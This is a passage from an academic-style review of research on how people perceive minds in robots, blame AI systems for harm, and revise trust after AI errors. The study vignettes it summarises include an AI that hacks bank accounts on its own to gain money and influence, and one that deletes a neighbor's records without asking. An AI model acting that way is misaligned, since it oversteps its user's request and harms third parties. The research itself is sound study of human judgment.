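The unresponsive robot scored even lower, at 2.42, so the attacking robot's low score is not evidence that the attack reduced its perceived feelings. The helper's score seems to have risen instead. Swiderska and Küster note that the helper wore an expression that viewers may have read as fear for the falling man, which would raise ratings of its capacity for emotion. The combined test of all three scales was also not significant (p = 0.070). They conclude that malevolent robots seemed to have less mind than benevolent "(and neutral)" ones, but the comparison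 with the unresponsive robot does not support including neutral robots.

The animations gave the clearest result. Swiderska and Küster removed the club and showed 129 people either a robot or a human. In one version, this figure kicked the old man in the back and he fell. In the other, it ran toward him as he began to fall and knelt beside him. Participants rated the kicker lower than the rescuer on agency, consciousness and experience.

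The table gives each effect size as partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that the agent's behavior accounts for, excluding variation due to other factors in the design.

| Experiment | Agency | Consciousness | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories: attack or failure to help | Lower for the attacker (0.05) | Lower for the attacker (0.04) | No reliable difference (0.01) |
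| Pictures: attack, help or no response | No reliable difference (0.02) | No reliable difference (0.02) | Attacker below helper but not below unresponsive robot (0.08) |
| Animations: kick or rescue | Lower for the kicker (0.16) | Lower for the kicker (0.13) | Lower for the kicker (0.06) |

The published statistics for the animations imply a gap in agency of about 0.9 standard deviations, or roughly one point on the seven-point scale, which is large for a clip of a single kick. The gap is hard to explain by viewers taking the kick for a malfunction, because they rated it highly intentional (6.30, against 4.52 for the rescue).

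The kick also lowered the ratings of the human figure, with no sign that the size of the drop depended on whether the kicker was a robot. Viewers rated the two nearly equal in agency overall (4.50 for the human and 4.35 for the robot), although they thought the human far more capable of experience (5.32 against 2.91). The drop was probably a reaction to wrongdoers in general and had little to do with machines.

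This result fits typecasting theory poorly, since the theory predicts that a kick and a rescue should raise perceived agency equally. But the animations included no bystander for comparison, so the gap could come from the kicker losing perceived agency, the rescuer gaining it, or both.

### When the robot is the victim

A better-known line of research finds that people see more mind in a robot when it suffers harm. *The Harm-Made Mind* (Ward, Olsen and Wegner, 2013) found that people attributed more mind to a robot, a corpse and a patient in a vegetative state after reading that someone had deliberately harmed them. In the robot's case, a scientist harmed it with a scalpel. These findings are easy to confuse with research on robots that cause harm, but they give no reason to expect that people would attribute more mind to a robot that harms someone.

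Ward and colleagues explained the effect in terms of typecasting. When people see someone do deliberate harm, they look for a victim to complete the event, and a victim must be able to suffer. But the effect reversed for a victim who clearly already had a mind. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm* describes the last experiment, in which people read about an employee named Sharon. They attributed less mind and less capacity for pain to her if her boss physically abused her than if he behaved normally.

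Later experiments found much smaller effects for robots. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* reports two close replications of the George study, with 429 and 677 participants. Stabbing George raised his perceived capacity for pain. In the larger experiment, it rose from 2.14 to 2.73 out of 7 when the story gave George emotional abilities and from 1.34 to 1.57 when it did not. Most participants still disagreed that he could feel pain. Describing him as emotional raised the ratings more than stabbing him did.

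Overall mind ratings did not rise at all. The researchers split the effect of harm into a part that ran through perceived pain and a remainder. In the smaller experiment, the two almost canceled out:

total effect (−0.05) = effect through pain (+0.13) + remaining effect (−0.18)

The larger experiment gave +0.20 and −0.21. The negative remainder came mainly from ratings of experience. To explain it, the researchers suggest that people may deny the robot a mind to justify what happened to it, or may react with sympathy and then remind themselves that it is only a machine. They also suggest that people may find a robot with feelings eerie and play down its mind to feel less uneasy.

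This split is uncertain because perceived pain is itself a judgment about George's mind, and the experimenters did not vary it separately. The negative effect that remains after accounting for pain may reflect how the statistical model divides two closely related ratings. The sum of the two effects is more reliable evidence, and it shows no change in the overall mind people attributed to George.

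Küster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, tried to separate the injury from the intention behind it. They showed each of 253 people one picture of a human or robotic face, with or without a burn. In the picture, a hand either pointed a taser at the face or offered it a flower. Participants rated the mind of the pictured human or robot, using the items for experience and consciousness.

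A visible burn raised ratings of perceived mind (p = 0.01). Based on averages of the published means, the rise was about 0.8 points for the human face and only 0.2 for the robotic one, but the experiment was too small to show that the two rises differed. Whether the hand held a taser or a flower made no reliable difference (p = 0.113). The difference became reliable only in a further analysis that held perceived pain and empathy constant, with the flower producing higher ratings.

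The flower did lower scores on a separate dehumanization scale by more than a point. Küster and Swiderska take this as evidence that kindness toward a victim humanizes it. But the scale included items about treating the victim as an object or as a means to an end, and pointing a taser at a face is similar, so participants may partly have been describing the hand's behavior.

Viewers also judged it less wrong to aim the taser at the robot (3.63 on the scale of right and wrong) than at the human (2.29). In the kicking experiment, viewers thought the old man suffered less when the other figure was a robot (5.68) than when it was a human (6.09). Swiderska and Küster speculate that harm seems less serious when a lesser mind inflicts it, but the robot average also includes the rescues, so it does not isolate the suffering caused by a robot's kick.

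### Why the cheating robot gained and the violent one did not

Much of the conflict comes from comparing different measurements. The cheating experiments mostly recorded whether people described the robot as an agent and mentioned its intentions, which is closer to measuring perceived intent than a list of mental capacities. The two kinds of experiment agree fairly well on perceived intent, since viewers found the clubbing and the kick more deliberate than the rescues.

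This difference in measures is the best-supported way to reconcile the findings, because the animation experiment measured both intent and agency in the same people. Viewers thought the kick was more intentional than the rescue, yet they gave the kicker less agency. An act can therefore look deliberate without looking intelligent or self-controlled. But the difference doesn't resolve the whole conflict, because intelligence is a capacity, and ratings of Kevin's intelligence held steady or rose slightly when he cheated at Battleship.

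The agency scales may also partly measure morality. Swiderska and Küster's included items on understanding right from wrong and understanding others. Someone who rates a violent robot low on those items may be condemning it, or drawing a fair conclusion from what it did, without thinking any less of its ability to plan. Phillips discusses a similar objection from the psychologist Paul Bloom, who worries that attributing any substantial negative trait to someone would count as dehumanization under such measures.

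The moral items probably cannot account for the whole drop. In the animations, the average of the seven agency items fell by about one point, which is a total of about seven points across the items. If only the two moral items had changed, each would have had to fall by about 3.5 points, from around 5 to nearly the bottom of the scale. Ratings of consciousness, which include no moral items, also fell in both the stories and the animations. A direct test would report each capacity separately, or at least split agency as Malle proposes.

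Violence may differ from cheating because it often seems pointless. A robot that changes its hand to win a game has an obvious goal, but it is hard to say what a caregiver robot gains by kicking an old man. Khamitov and colleagues tested a version of this idea with human offenders. Readers attributed more agency to a mugger who needed money for food than to one who mugged for fun (3.79 against 3.26).

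The same study varied whether the victim was the reader's mother or a gang member. Readers were much more eager to punish the man who had mugged their mother, but they did not rate his agency any lower than that of the man who had mugged the gang member. This suggests people infer a lack of agency from the act, rather than denying it just to justify revenge. None of these robot experiments varied the attacker's reason, although that would be easy to do in a story.

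A lack of purpose cannot explain everything either. The man who stole his clients' investments had an obvious motive and must have planned the thefts, yet he scored 1.7 points below the teacher. So even profitable cheating can lower the agency attributed to a person. Ullman and colleagues saw a slight version of this effect in their videos, where the man seemed less intelligent when he cheated but the robot did not.

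What people already believe the agent can do may therefore matter as much as the act. People already assume a financial adviser can make plans, so his fraud reveals only his bad character. A game-playing robot that cheats may reveal an ability that viewers did not know it had. The animated robot ran, kicked and knelt much as the human did, and viewers attributed almost as much agency to it, so its kick could reveal little new about its abilities. This explanation fits most of the results, but it remains a guess until someone varies how capable a robot looks before it does something wrong.

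The difference between live play and stories seems less important. Swiderska and Küster's participants never met a robot, whereas most of the cheating experiments had people play against one. But Ullman and colleagues also used videos, and people did not see their cheating robot as less intelligent. Insults and swearing during live games did not make people less likely to describe the robot as an agent. Playing in person may still change how strongly people react to an attack.

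The choice of comparison matters more. Researchers compared cheating robots with robots that played fairly or stretched their hands, but they compared the animated kicker with a rescuer. A rescue can raise ratings by itself, as seems to have happened with the helpful robot with the frightened face. Khamitov and colleagues included a neutral man, a retail worker, so their first study gives a rough idea of the relative effects of harming and helping. The mugger scored 2.60 points below the man who helped others. He scored 1.71 points below the retail worker, who scored 0.89 points below the helper.

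So people do attribute less agency to human wrongdoers than to ordinary people, although about a third of the gap between the good man and the wrongdoer in that study came from the good man being rated above an ordinary person. The evidence for robots is thinner. In the stories, the attacker scored lower on agency than a robot that neither attacked nor helped, but that robot had failed to catch a falling man, so it was a poor stand-in for an ordinary robot. In the pictures, the attacker and the unresponsive robot did not differ reliably in agency. An animation of a robot that simply walks past the old man would provide the missing comparison, particularly if another robot cheated him at cards and viewers rated all the robots on the same list of capacities.

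None of these experiments used a language model, so the results may not carry over to chatbots. A chatbot that insults someone has no body to look threatening, and it has just shown that it can communicate and keep track of a conversation. The usual agency scale includes both communication and memory, and people may find these hard to deny. If people do see less of a mind in a chatbot after it behaves badly, the drop may be mostly in how well they think it understands right from wrong.

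## How people judge intent and assign blame

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, cite experiments in which roughly 60 to 70 percent of participants felt comfortable blaming an artificial agent for breaking a moral norm. But people who think a violent robot has a poor grasp of right and wrong have a reason to go easy on it, just as they go easy on a toddler who breaks a vase because the toddler does not know any better.

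Researchers disagree about whether machines get more or less blame than people. Some of the disagreement comes from comparing machines with different people. An AI system can get more blame than the person who used it but less than a person who did the same thing in its place.

### The path model of blame

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, set out the *path model of blame*, which describes the questions people work through before they blame someone:

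1. Has something happened that breaks a norm?
2. Did an agent cause it? If not, people may feel angry or sad, but they have nobody to blame.
3. Did the agent do it intentionally?
4. If so, what were the agent's reasons? Self-defense lowers blame, while selfishness or revenge raises it.
5. If not, did the agent have a duty to prevent the harm, and the capacity to prevent it? People blame the agent only if they think it had both.

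Suppose a pharmacist hands a customer the wrong medicine. If she did it on purpose, people will want to know why. If it was a mistake, they will ask whether she should have checked the label and whether checking would have helped. If the manufacturer mislabeled the bottle, she could not have known, and people will blame the manufacturer instead. People do not always consider these questions in order. When they hear about a school shooting, for example, they answer most of them at once.

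Blame often accompanies anger and the judgment that an act was wrong, but it differs from both. Blame is directed at whoever committed the act rather than at the act itself, and people can be angry about something, such as the weather, without blaming anyone. Malle and colleagues also point out that people can call something wrong without giving a reason, but are expected to explain why someone deserves blame.

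Machines fit this model badly at almost every step. When a person acts freely, people usually look no further for a cause, but they can trace a machine's action to a user, a developer and perhaps an owner. According to Malle and colleagues, a suitable target of blame must also be able to understand and remember norms and use them to control its behavior. They allow for partial cases, such as a 12-year-old who commits murder. A chatbot can recite the rule against theft, but after it steals something, people may well doubt that the rule controls its behavior.

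Intent is also hard to establish. In the model, an intentional act involves a desire, a belief, an intention, skill and awareness, and people may grant a machine only some of these. Readers who rated a caregiver robot's attack as more accidental than intentional would next ask about duty and capacity, and those questions tend to shift blame to people. A robot can have a job, but it is less clear that it has duties, and people may think it could have acted differently only if someone had built it differently.

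Finally, blame in this model is a way to correct behavior. Criticism can shame a careless pharmacist into checking labels, but criticizing a machine may achieve little unless the complaint reaches someone who can change the machine.

### An AI that hacks a bank

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies using a story about an AI system that breaks into hundreds of bank accounts. Participants in Britain and the United States rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the losses, how well it could have foreseen them and how much blame it deserved. In the basic version, a user named Henry Brown asks the AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides by itself to hack the accounts. The 50 people who read this version gave the AI 78 for blame and Brown 45.

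When participants explained their ratings, they most often mentioned intent and foresight (26 percent of responses), followed by the AI's autonomy (20 percent) and broken norms (18 percent).

The second study varied how much the AI chose for itself, with just over 50 people reading each version:

| What the AI chose | AI as cause | Brown as cause | Blame for the AI | Blame for Brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
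| Nothing: Brown orders the hack | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| The means | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| The goal and the means | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Carro and Lagnado use low, medium and high agency to describe how much freedom the story gives the AI. They did not measure how much capacity for planning or self-control readers saw in it.

The AI broke into the bank in all three versions of the story, but people blamed it far more when it had chosen to. They also thought it better able to foresee the losses when it chose the method than when it followed an order (69 versus 52). However, some of the difference in blame may be due to how the story describes Brown. When he orders the hack, the story calls him "a malicious user", which gives readers a villain to blame as well as the AI.

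Letting the AI choose its own goal made no measurable difference. In that version, the AI works out that money would increase its influence and robs the bank to get it. With groups of this size, a difference of about ten points could have gone undetected, but the averages show no sign of one.

This is hard to reconcile with the path model, in which reasons matter once people see an act as intentional. Stealing to gain power seems a worse reason than stealing to do what a user asked. Perhaps readers did not take the AI's reasons seriously, or perhaps robbing a bank was bad enough that the motive hardly mattered.

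Brown's blame rating in the last version was surprisingly high, averaging 49, even though he only tells the AI that he wants to raise money for a political campaign and doesn't ask it for anything. Individual ratings varied widely, so the average probably combines ratings from people who blamed him heavily and people who hardly blamed him.

In the third study, the AI gave the instruction and Brown hacked the accounts. Combining this study with the second gives an average blame rating for a human and an AI in each role:

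| Role | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hack | 87 | 57 |
| Follows the order | 87 | 47 |
| Asks only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Decides to hack | 94 | 74 |

When the AI decided to hack, people blamed it more than Brown (74 versus 50), but they blamed a human who made the same decision even more (94). In every role, the AI received at least 20 points less blame than a human did.

The gap was widest for following an order. Carro and Lagnado suggest that because a human can refuse, one who obeys seems to share the aim, whereas an AI seems to have less choice. This is not a randomized comparison, because the two studies recruited people separately, and those in the third were about seven years older on average. Readers may also have found the AI's motive in the swapped story, to fund its own political campaign, silly.

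The fourth study added the AI's developer. When Brown asked only for money and the developer had not tested the system properly, the developer got the most blame (82), followed by the AI (68) and Brown (36). When Brown ordered the hack and the developer had released the system knowing it could find ways to attack banks, Brown got 88, the developer 78 and the AI 49. The developer intended no theft in either story, so under the path model its high ratings would reflect its duty to test the system or act on the tests, and its capacity to delay the release.

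Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding the developer reduced the blame for Brown but not for the AI. That conclusion depends on their comparison group, which came from the second study, where the story mentions Brown's political campaign. The developer story leaves the campaign out, so the basic version from the first study is a closer match. Compared with that version, blame fell by about 9 points for Brown and 10 for the AI, and judging by the published figures, only the AI's drop is reliable, though barely. The developer story also has Brown go grocery shopping while the AI runs unsupervised, which gives readers a new reason to blame him.

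The last study split the AI into a language model, which interpreted Brown's request and planned the hack, and an "agentic tool", which carried it out. When Brown asked only for money, the blame scores were 79 for the tool, 70 for the language model and 28 for Brown. The tool scored highest even though readers looking for intent might be expected to blame the planner most. But the difference between the two components was modest (p = 0.039), and the story described only the tool as acting "autonomously". When Brown ordered the hack, the components scored almost the same (50 and 48).

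Brown's blame rating of 28 is well below the 45 he received in the basic version. Participants rated each party on a separate scale and could have blamed all of them fully, but naming more parties still seems to have reduced his blame. The paper also reports that splitting the AI into two components made it seem less of a cause, lowering its rating from 80 to 69. But 69 is the rating for the language model alone, and the average for the two components is about 74.

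### When the law rules out blaming the AI

A court cannot find an AI system at fault, because the law does not treat it as a person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how jurors reassign the blame they would otherwise give it. They recruited 199 Americans with at least a bachelor's degree as mock jurors and gave each of them two of four invented cases. After some training in what counts as legal fault, the jurors divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that developed and deployed the AI, and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that the AI could not legally be at fault and had them divide the full 100 percent again among the other three.

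Of the 190 jurors whose answers passed the checks, 69 (36 percent) gave the AI some fault in at least one case. Whether jurors blamed the AI depended heavily on what it had done. In one case, a restaurant owner asked an AI to fix a slow website, and it deleted a neighbor's business records from the server they shared. Jurors gave the AI some fault in 37 percent of the answers on that case, but in only 10 percent on a weight-loss case in which the AI's diet plan was safe and a friend's advice to fast caused the harm.

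The 36 percent is lower than the 60 to 70 percent in the experiments that Stuart and Kneer cite. Every point the jurors gave the AI had to come from someone else, which may have discouraged them. They had also just learned a strict definition of fault.

Some jurors treated the AI as separate from its maker. One gave it 65 percent of the fault for the lost records because it had deleted them "without checking with anyone first". Another gave it 20 percent of the fault for leaking an author's manuscript, explaining that "it is up to the deployer to teach it".

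Three jurors happened to give the same first answer in the manuscript case: 10 percent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. They then moved the AI's 15 points in different ways:

| What the juror did | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's share to the company | 10 | 55 | 35 |
| Spread it in proportion | 12 | 47 | 41 |
| Raised the victim and the user, lowered the company | 25 | 30 | 45 |

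The second row follows the formula that many American courts use when one party cannot pay:

new share = 100 × old share ÷ (100 − the AI's share)

For the company, this gives 100 × 40 ÷ 85, or about 47.

Nguyen and colleagues call it *blame leakage* when the AI's share of the blame ends up with the victim or the user. Blame leaked in 71 of 97 answers (73 percent) if the company ought to absorb the AI's whole share, and in 26 of 95 (27 percent) if spreading that share in proportion is acceptable. The lower figure is better evidence that jurors actively shifted blame, since the higher one includes people who only scaled up their first answer. Even the lower figure may be too high, because some people will change their minds about a case for other reasons, and no group answered twice with the AI still on the list to show how many.

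The higher figure is a better guide to who pays. Some American states award nothing to a victim who is at least 50 percent at fault. If a victim has 45 percent of the blame and the AI has 15 percent, dividing the AI's share proportionally among the other parties would raise the victim's share to 53 percent, and the victim would lose the whole award in those states.

How much jurors blamed the AI was not clearly related to how much mind they perceived in AI systems. Blame correlated at 0.12 with perceived agency and 0.11 with perceived experience, and neither correlation was reliably different from zero. But the jurors rated the AI systems they use in daily life rather than the ones in the cases, and two thirds of them rated both experience items at zero. Someone who sees no mind in a chatbot could still read about an AI that deletes files on its own initiative and attribute a decision to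 it. These correlations are therefore weak evidence against a link between blame and the mind people perceive in the AI that caused the harm.

The study also tested the path model on the victim, the company and the user. Jurors answered yes or no on whether each party had caused the harm, intended it, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it. In pairs where the model predicted more blame for one party, that party received at least as large a share of the fault as the other 84 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. The model was much worse at predicting the size of the shares. Parties with identical answers received shares within ten points of each other in only 37 percent of pairs, compared with 27 percent by chance.

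In a final round, jurors learned how their fault percentages would translate into money. Few then changed a party's percentage enough to cross a legal threshold, and those who did and explained why usually cited the facts of the case. One juror cut the victim's fault from 50 to 49 percent, just enough for the victim to keep the compensation, and gave almost the same explanation as before. This fits the claim by Malle and colleagues that blame requires grounds, though the grounds people give may not be their actual reasons.

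### A machine and a person in the same role

Stuart and Kneer compared a machine with a person in the same role. Their 513 American participants read about Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that "can make its own decisions". In some versions, Jarvis knew about the pollution. The weather also varied, so either many local people became seriously ill or heavy rain diluted the fertilizer and nobody did.

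Participants judged polluting the water equally wrong whoever did it, but they blamed the robot somewhat less. Blame depended far more on what Jarvis knew (partial eta squared of 0.22) than on whether Jarvis was a robot (0.04). Polluting the water breaks a norm no matter who does it, but in the path model blame also requires a suitable target, which can explain why the robot got less blame for an equally wrong act.

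The robot got less blame when people fell ill than when nobody did. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once somebody gets hurt, people sense the danger of letting the responsible humans escape blame. This is plausible, but they did not ask how much the farming company was to blame, so their data cannot show whether blame shifted to the company. The effect was only just significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it did not (p = 0.078).

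The Jarvis finding also fits poorly with *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022), which describes more than 80 experiments suggesting that people judge machines mainly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. If people judged Jarvis that way, the illness should have led them to blame the robot more.

In a 2018 study by Shank and DeSanti, people read about seven violations based on real events. In one, an AI judging a beauty contest picked almost only lighter-skinned women. According to Stuart and Kneer, participants were comfortable calling the AI's action wrong, but fewer than half would call it a moral violation. Nguyen and colleagues add that a moral violation in the story made people see the AI as more in the wrong, but did not change how they saw its programmers, its users or the organization responsible for it.

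Mind perception mattered more in this study than it did for the mock jurors. The more mind people saw in the AI, the more intentional and wrong its action seemed. Explaining how the algorithm worked led people to see more mind in the AI and to blame it more. Perhaps the explanation gave them something like a reason for the act, instead of making the AI seem more like a mere mechanism as one might expect. In a follow-up study with Maninger, people usually thought the AI was less at fault than the humans involved.

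People also seem to resent a machine's mistakes less than a person's. In *Why human mistakes hurt more?* (Qin, Zhou and Zhong, 2025), 250 people responded to errors by a human or an AI. The human's errors drew stronger negative emotions, whether minor or serious. The gap was smaller among people who attributed more experience (the capacity to feel) to AI, while perceived agency made no significant difference. This suggests that seeing feelings in a machine may make people react to its mistakes more as they would to a person's. The result does not show whether people blame humans or AI more, since people can be angry without blaming anyone.

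Machines can also get more blame than people for the same choice. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz used a dilemma in which an agent can let four people die or sacrifice one to save them. Participants blamed robots more for doing nothing than for acting, but blamed humans more for acting than for doing nothing. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz report similar judgments in the United States and Japan.

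The likely reason is that people expect different things of robots and humans. They expect a robot to save the larger number of people, so a robot that does nothing breaks a norm at the first step of the path model, while a human who cannot bring himself to kill someone does not. When the same norm applies to both, the difference may disappear. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that people blamed whoever had broken a norm, whether human or machine. It also found that blaming one party more led people to blame the other less.

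Expectations probably explain some of the mixed results on self-driving cars too. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites one study in which people held an autonomous vehicle less responsible than a human driver for an equally severe accident, and another in which they blamed the automation more. A short description of a crash leaves out much about who should or could have prevented it, and readers may make different assumptions.

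EASP's *Social Psychology in the Age of AI* (2026), the program of a European social psychology conference, summarizes seven studies by Meyers and colleagues in which an AI made a mistake while driving, investing, performing surgery or reading medical scans. People blamed the human in charge much more if the machine had a manual mode, by 0.81 standard deviations on average. A manual mode gave the human a way to prevent the harm. Most people also said they would rather buy a self-driving car with a manual mode, even if it cost more and even if the AI drove better than a human, so many of them would be choosing the car that exposes them to more blame.

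Whether people blame an AI more or less than a person therefore depends first on who that person is. People blame an AI more than its user if the AI chose the harmful act, and less if it only followed an order. They usually blame it somewhat less than a human in the same role, unless they hold it to a stricter norm, as they do in the sacrifice dilemma. Either comparison can change if the story includes a developer or an owner who should have stepped in.

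### Why people punish a machine

People punish one another to get even, to deter or to reform, but none of these aims makes obvious sense for a machine. In three experiments, De Mello and Inzlicht asked what people hope to achieve by punishing an AI. When participants thought about AI wrongdoing in the abstract, their first intuition was to punish the AI's creators.

In the other two experiments, participants dealt directly with an AI that had committed a moral violation in a trust game, in which players decide whether to rely on each other with tokens at stake. Participants preferred taking tokens away from the AI to options meant to reform or deter it, even when they knew it would not be aware of the punishment.

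De Mello and Inzlicht conclude that people want retribution against machines much as they do against other people. But taking tokens also makes the totals more equal, so some participants may have cared more about a fair result than about punishing the AI.

The change of target matters for research on blame because most participants in the studies above had only read about the machines they judged. The mock jurors had time to weigh the duties of a company they would never deal with. The neighbor whose business records the AI deleted might be angrier at the AI and less interested in who had failed to supervise it.

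## How one error changes estimates of what the system can do

The restaurant owner whose AI deleted a neighbor's business records has to decide who is to blame. If the same system also does the restaurant's bookkeeping, the owner also has to decide whether to keep using it for that after one failure on a different job.

People who botch a simple job usually do worse on difficult ones too, so the owner could judge a human technician fairly well from such a mistake. Researchers have tested whether people reason the same way about AI, and how much this misleads them. These studies mostly measure judgments of ability, which is one part of trustworthiness, and they use wrong answers and failed tasks rather than attacks or cheating.

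### When people assume that AI struggles where they do

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, describe a habit they call *human projection*. It combines two assumptions. One is that a system has a single level of ability in a field such as mathematics, so that an abler system does at least as well on every task in the field. The other is that tasks people find hard are also hard for AI. The second assumption can hold to any degree, which the model expresses as a number λ between 0 and 1:

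perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

At λ = 1, people judge difficulty for the AI entirely by human standards. At λ = 0, they see it correctly.

An invented example shows why an easy failure then does so much damage. Suppose a user thinks that a new system is either able or weak, with even odds. The user expects an able system to pass 95 percent of easy tasks and 60 percent of hard ones, and a weak system to pass 60 percent of easy tasks and 20 percent of hard ones. The user then sees a single result:

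| Result | Probability if able | Probability if weak | Chance that the system is weak, given the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy task | 5% | 40% | 89% |
| Fails a hard task | 40% | 80% | 67% |
| Passes an easy task | 95% | 60% | 39% |
| Passes a hard task | 60% | 20% | 25% |

The first figure in the last column is 40 ÷ (40 + 5), or 89 percent. A weak system is eight times as likely as an able one to fail an easy task but only twice as likely to fail a hard one, so the easy failure has four times the diagnosticity. For the same reason, passing a hard task is stronger evidence of ability than passing an easy one.

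This reasoning is sound if the table describes the machine correctly. But if human difficulty has no bearing on what the AI gets wrong, an able system might pass 77.5 percent of both easy and hard tasks and a weak one 40 percent, the same averages as before. Any failure should then make the user 73 percent sure that the system is weak, because 60 ÷ (60 + 22.5) = 0.73. A user who still reasons from the table will be 89 percent sure after a failure on an easy task, which is too harsh, and 67 percent sure after a failure on a hard one, which is a little too lenient.

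Someone who knows almost nothing about how a system works may do well to start from how people would perform, since working out the system's strengths one task at a time could take much longer. Dreyfuss and Raux don't call this shortcut a bias. How much error it introduces depends on how closely the machine's difficulties resemble human ones.

### Predicting ChatGPT's mathematics

For their first experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for humans poorly predicted how an AI would perform. They collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, ranging from fourth grade to high school, and measured each problem's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5, in the version available in August 2023, answered 82 percent correctly, compared with 67 percent for the average person, and failed about a fifth of the problems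 at every level of human difficulty. These figures are out of date, and they matter here only because they let the researchers compare people's beliefs about a particular system with its actual performance.

People expected ChatGPT to do worse on harder problems, but its performance was flat across difficulty levels. Participants gave it about a 90 percent chance of solving the easiest problems and 65 percent for the hardest, so they overestimated it on the easiest and underestimated it on the hardest. Another group made the same predictions about a randomly chosen person, and that group's estimates fell about twice as steeply with difficulty.

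The gentler slope for ChatGPT might mean that people only partly project human difficulty onto AI. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest another reason, that people expect computers to be good at mathematics. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about the human test-takers, the slope for humans was nearly the same as the slope for ChatGPT.

The researchers then asked participants to estimate ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, showed them its real answer to a different problem, and asked for the estimate again. This second problem was either easy or hard, and ChatGPT's answer was either right or wrong. As the model predicts, estimates fell more after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one, and rose more after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one.

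Failing an easy problem lowered estimates of ChatGPT's ability by roughly five points more than failing a hard one, a modest difference. The drop after a failure shrank by 0.076 points for each extra point of difficulty on a 100-point scale, and the easy and hard problems were about 68 points apart. The same calculation gives a difference of about 11 points when a human failed. After a success, difficulty made a difference of about 13 points for ChatGPT.

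The choice of problem may have reduced the effect. Everyone was predicting how ChatGPT would do on a hard problem, and a failure on another hard problem is fairly direct evidence about that. A failure on an easy problem may be more alarming in general but less relevant to that prediction, and Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that these two influences partly offset each other.

### A humanlike assistant and a black box

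One wrong answer would matter less if people corrected their view as they saw more of the system, but Dreyfuss and Raux argue that human projection can prevent this correction. Suppose a company believes in a single level of ability and uses AI only for tasks that people find hard. If the AI beats its employees, the company will conclude that the AI must be better at the easy tasks too and hand those over. If the AI does worse than the employees, the company will drop it altogether. In their model, a company that fully projects human difficulty onto AI never settles on using it for only one kind of task, even when that would be most profitable.

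A company that uses no AI can stay that way indefinitely, because no one there sees results that might change their mind. The same could happen to a person who gives up on a system after it makes one silly mistake.

To test the theory, the researchers had participants assign 60 math problems, one at a time, to a human or an AI and see whether the one they chose got the answer right. Humans solved 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of both. At the end, participants chose who would do ten more easy problems and ten more hard ones. The best choice was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI, for an expected 14.4 correct answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 if the AI did them all.

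For 59 participants, the AI was called "Morgan" and had a humanlike logo, and its answers appeared as if someone were typing them. For the other 58, it was a "black box" that the instructions described without reference to a person. In the Morgan group, 34 percent gave the AI both kinds of problem, compared with 15 percent in the black-box group (p = 0.016). Fifty-five percent of the Morgan group made the best choice, compared with 73 percent of the black-box group.

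The groups were small, but an earlier sample of 309 people also handed everything to the AI less often when it was described as a black box. That sample did not make the best choice more often, apparently because many of them misjudged which problems were hard for people. The second time, the researchers made the difficulty clearer by labeling the problems as grade-school or high-school level. The black-box description also lowered people's expectations of the AI, but the difference between the groups remained after the researchers accounted for those expectations.

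More than half of the participants in both groups made the mixed choice, which, according to the theory, someone who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI would not make. So after 60 problems, most people could learn that the AI was better at one kind of task and worse at the other. The humanlike presentation made this harder to see. It also led people to use the AI too much, so human projection doesn't always make people use an AI too little. Dreyfuss and Raux had chosen the success rates to make overuse likely, and an AI that failed mostly on easy problems early on could well have led to underuse.

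### Two ways to misunderstand a parent

Some errors look absurd even when they do no more harm than errors that seem reasonable. Dreyfuss and Raux studied them with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey generated a set of questions and answers from parenting books and articles, and people checked them. It compares a user's question with those in the set and displays the answer to the closest match. When it fails, the user gets a good answer to a different question.

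A parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install one, or a discussion of baby food brands. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake. The researchers searched real conversations for pairs like this, in which two users asked the same thing in different words and Dewey misunderstood both. One group of parents rated how useful the answers were. Others estimated how likely a reasonable human would be to misunderstand the question in the same way. The researchers kept the five pairs in which the answers were equally useless but differed widely in how reasonable they seemed.

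Another 905 current or expecting parents read five conversations. The first three contained useful answers and were the same for everyone. In the last two, about half the parents saw reasonable errors and the rest saw unreasonable ones. Parents then lowered their estimates of Dewey's accuracy, and the drop was 80 percent larger after unreasonable errors. Finally, they chose between links to the chatbot and to a collection of parenting articles. After unreasonable errors, 39 percent chose the chatbot, compared with 49 percent after reasonable ones (p = 0.005).

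Over the next three weeks, 1.3 percent of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3 percent of the second (about 15) asked Dewey something. With so few people, the result for later use is fragile (p = 0.045). The choice of link is better evidence, because parents could take only one and lost something if they chose badly.

It is less certain that the parents were wrong to react this way. Both groups were judging the same chatbot, which users rated as very helpful overall, so how strange the two errors were had nothing to do with how good it was. But the parents could not know that. A system that confuses car seats with baby food might plausibly be worse at matching questions than one that confuses two questions about car seats. To show that the inference is mistaken in general, researchers would have to check across many chatbots whether the ones that make absurd errors also make more errors.

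### When easy errors made little difference

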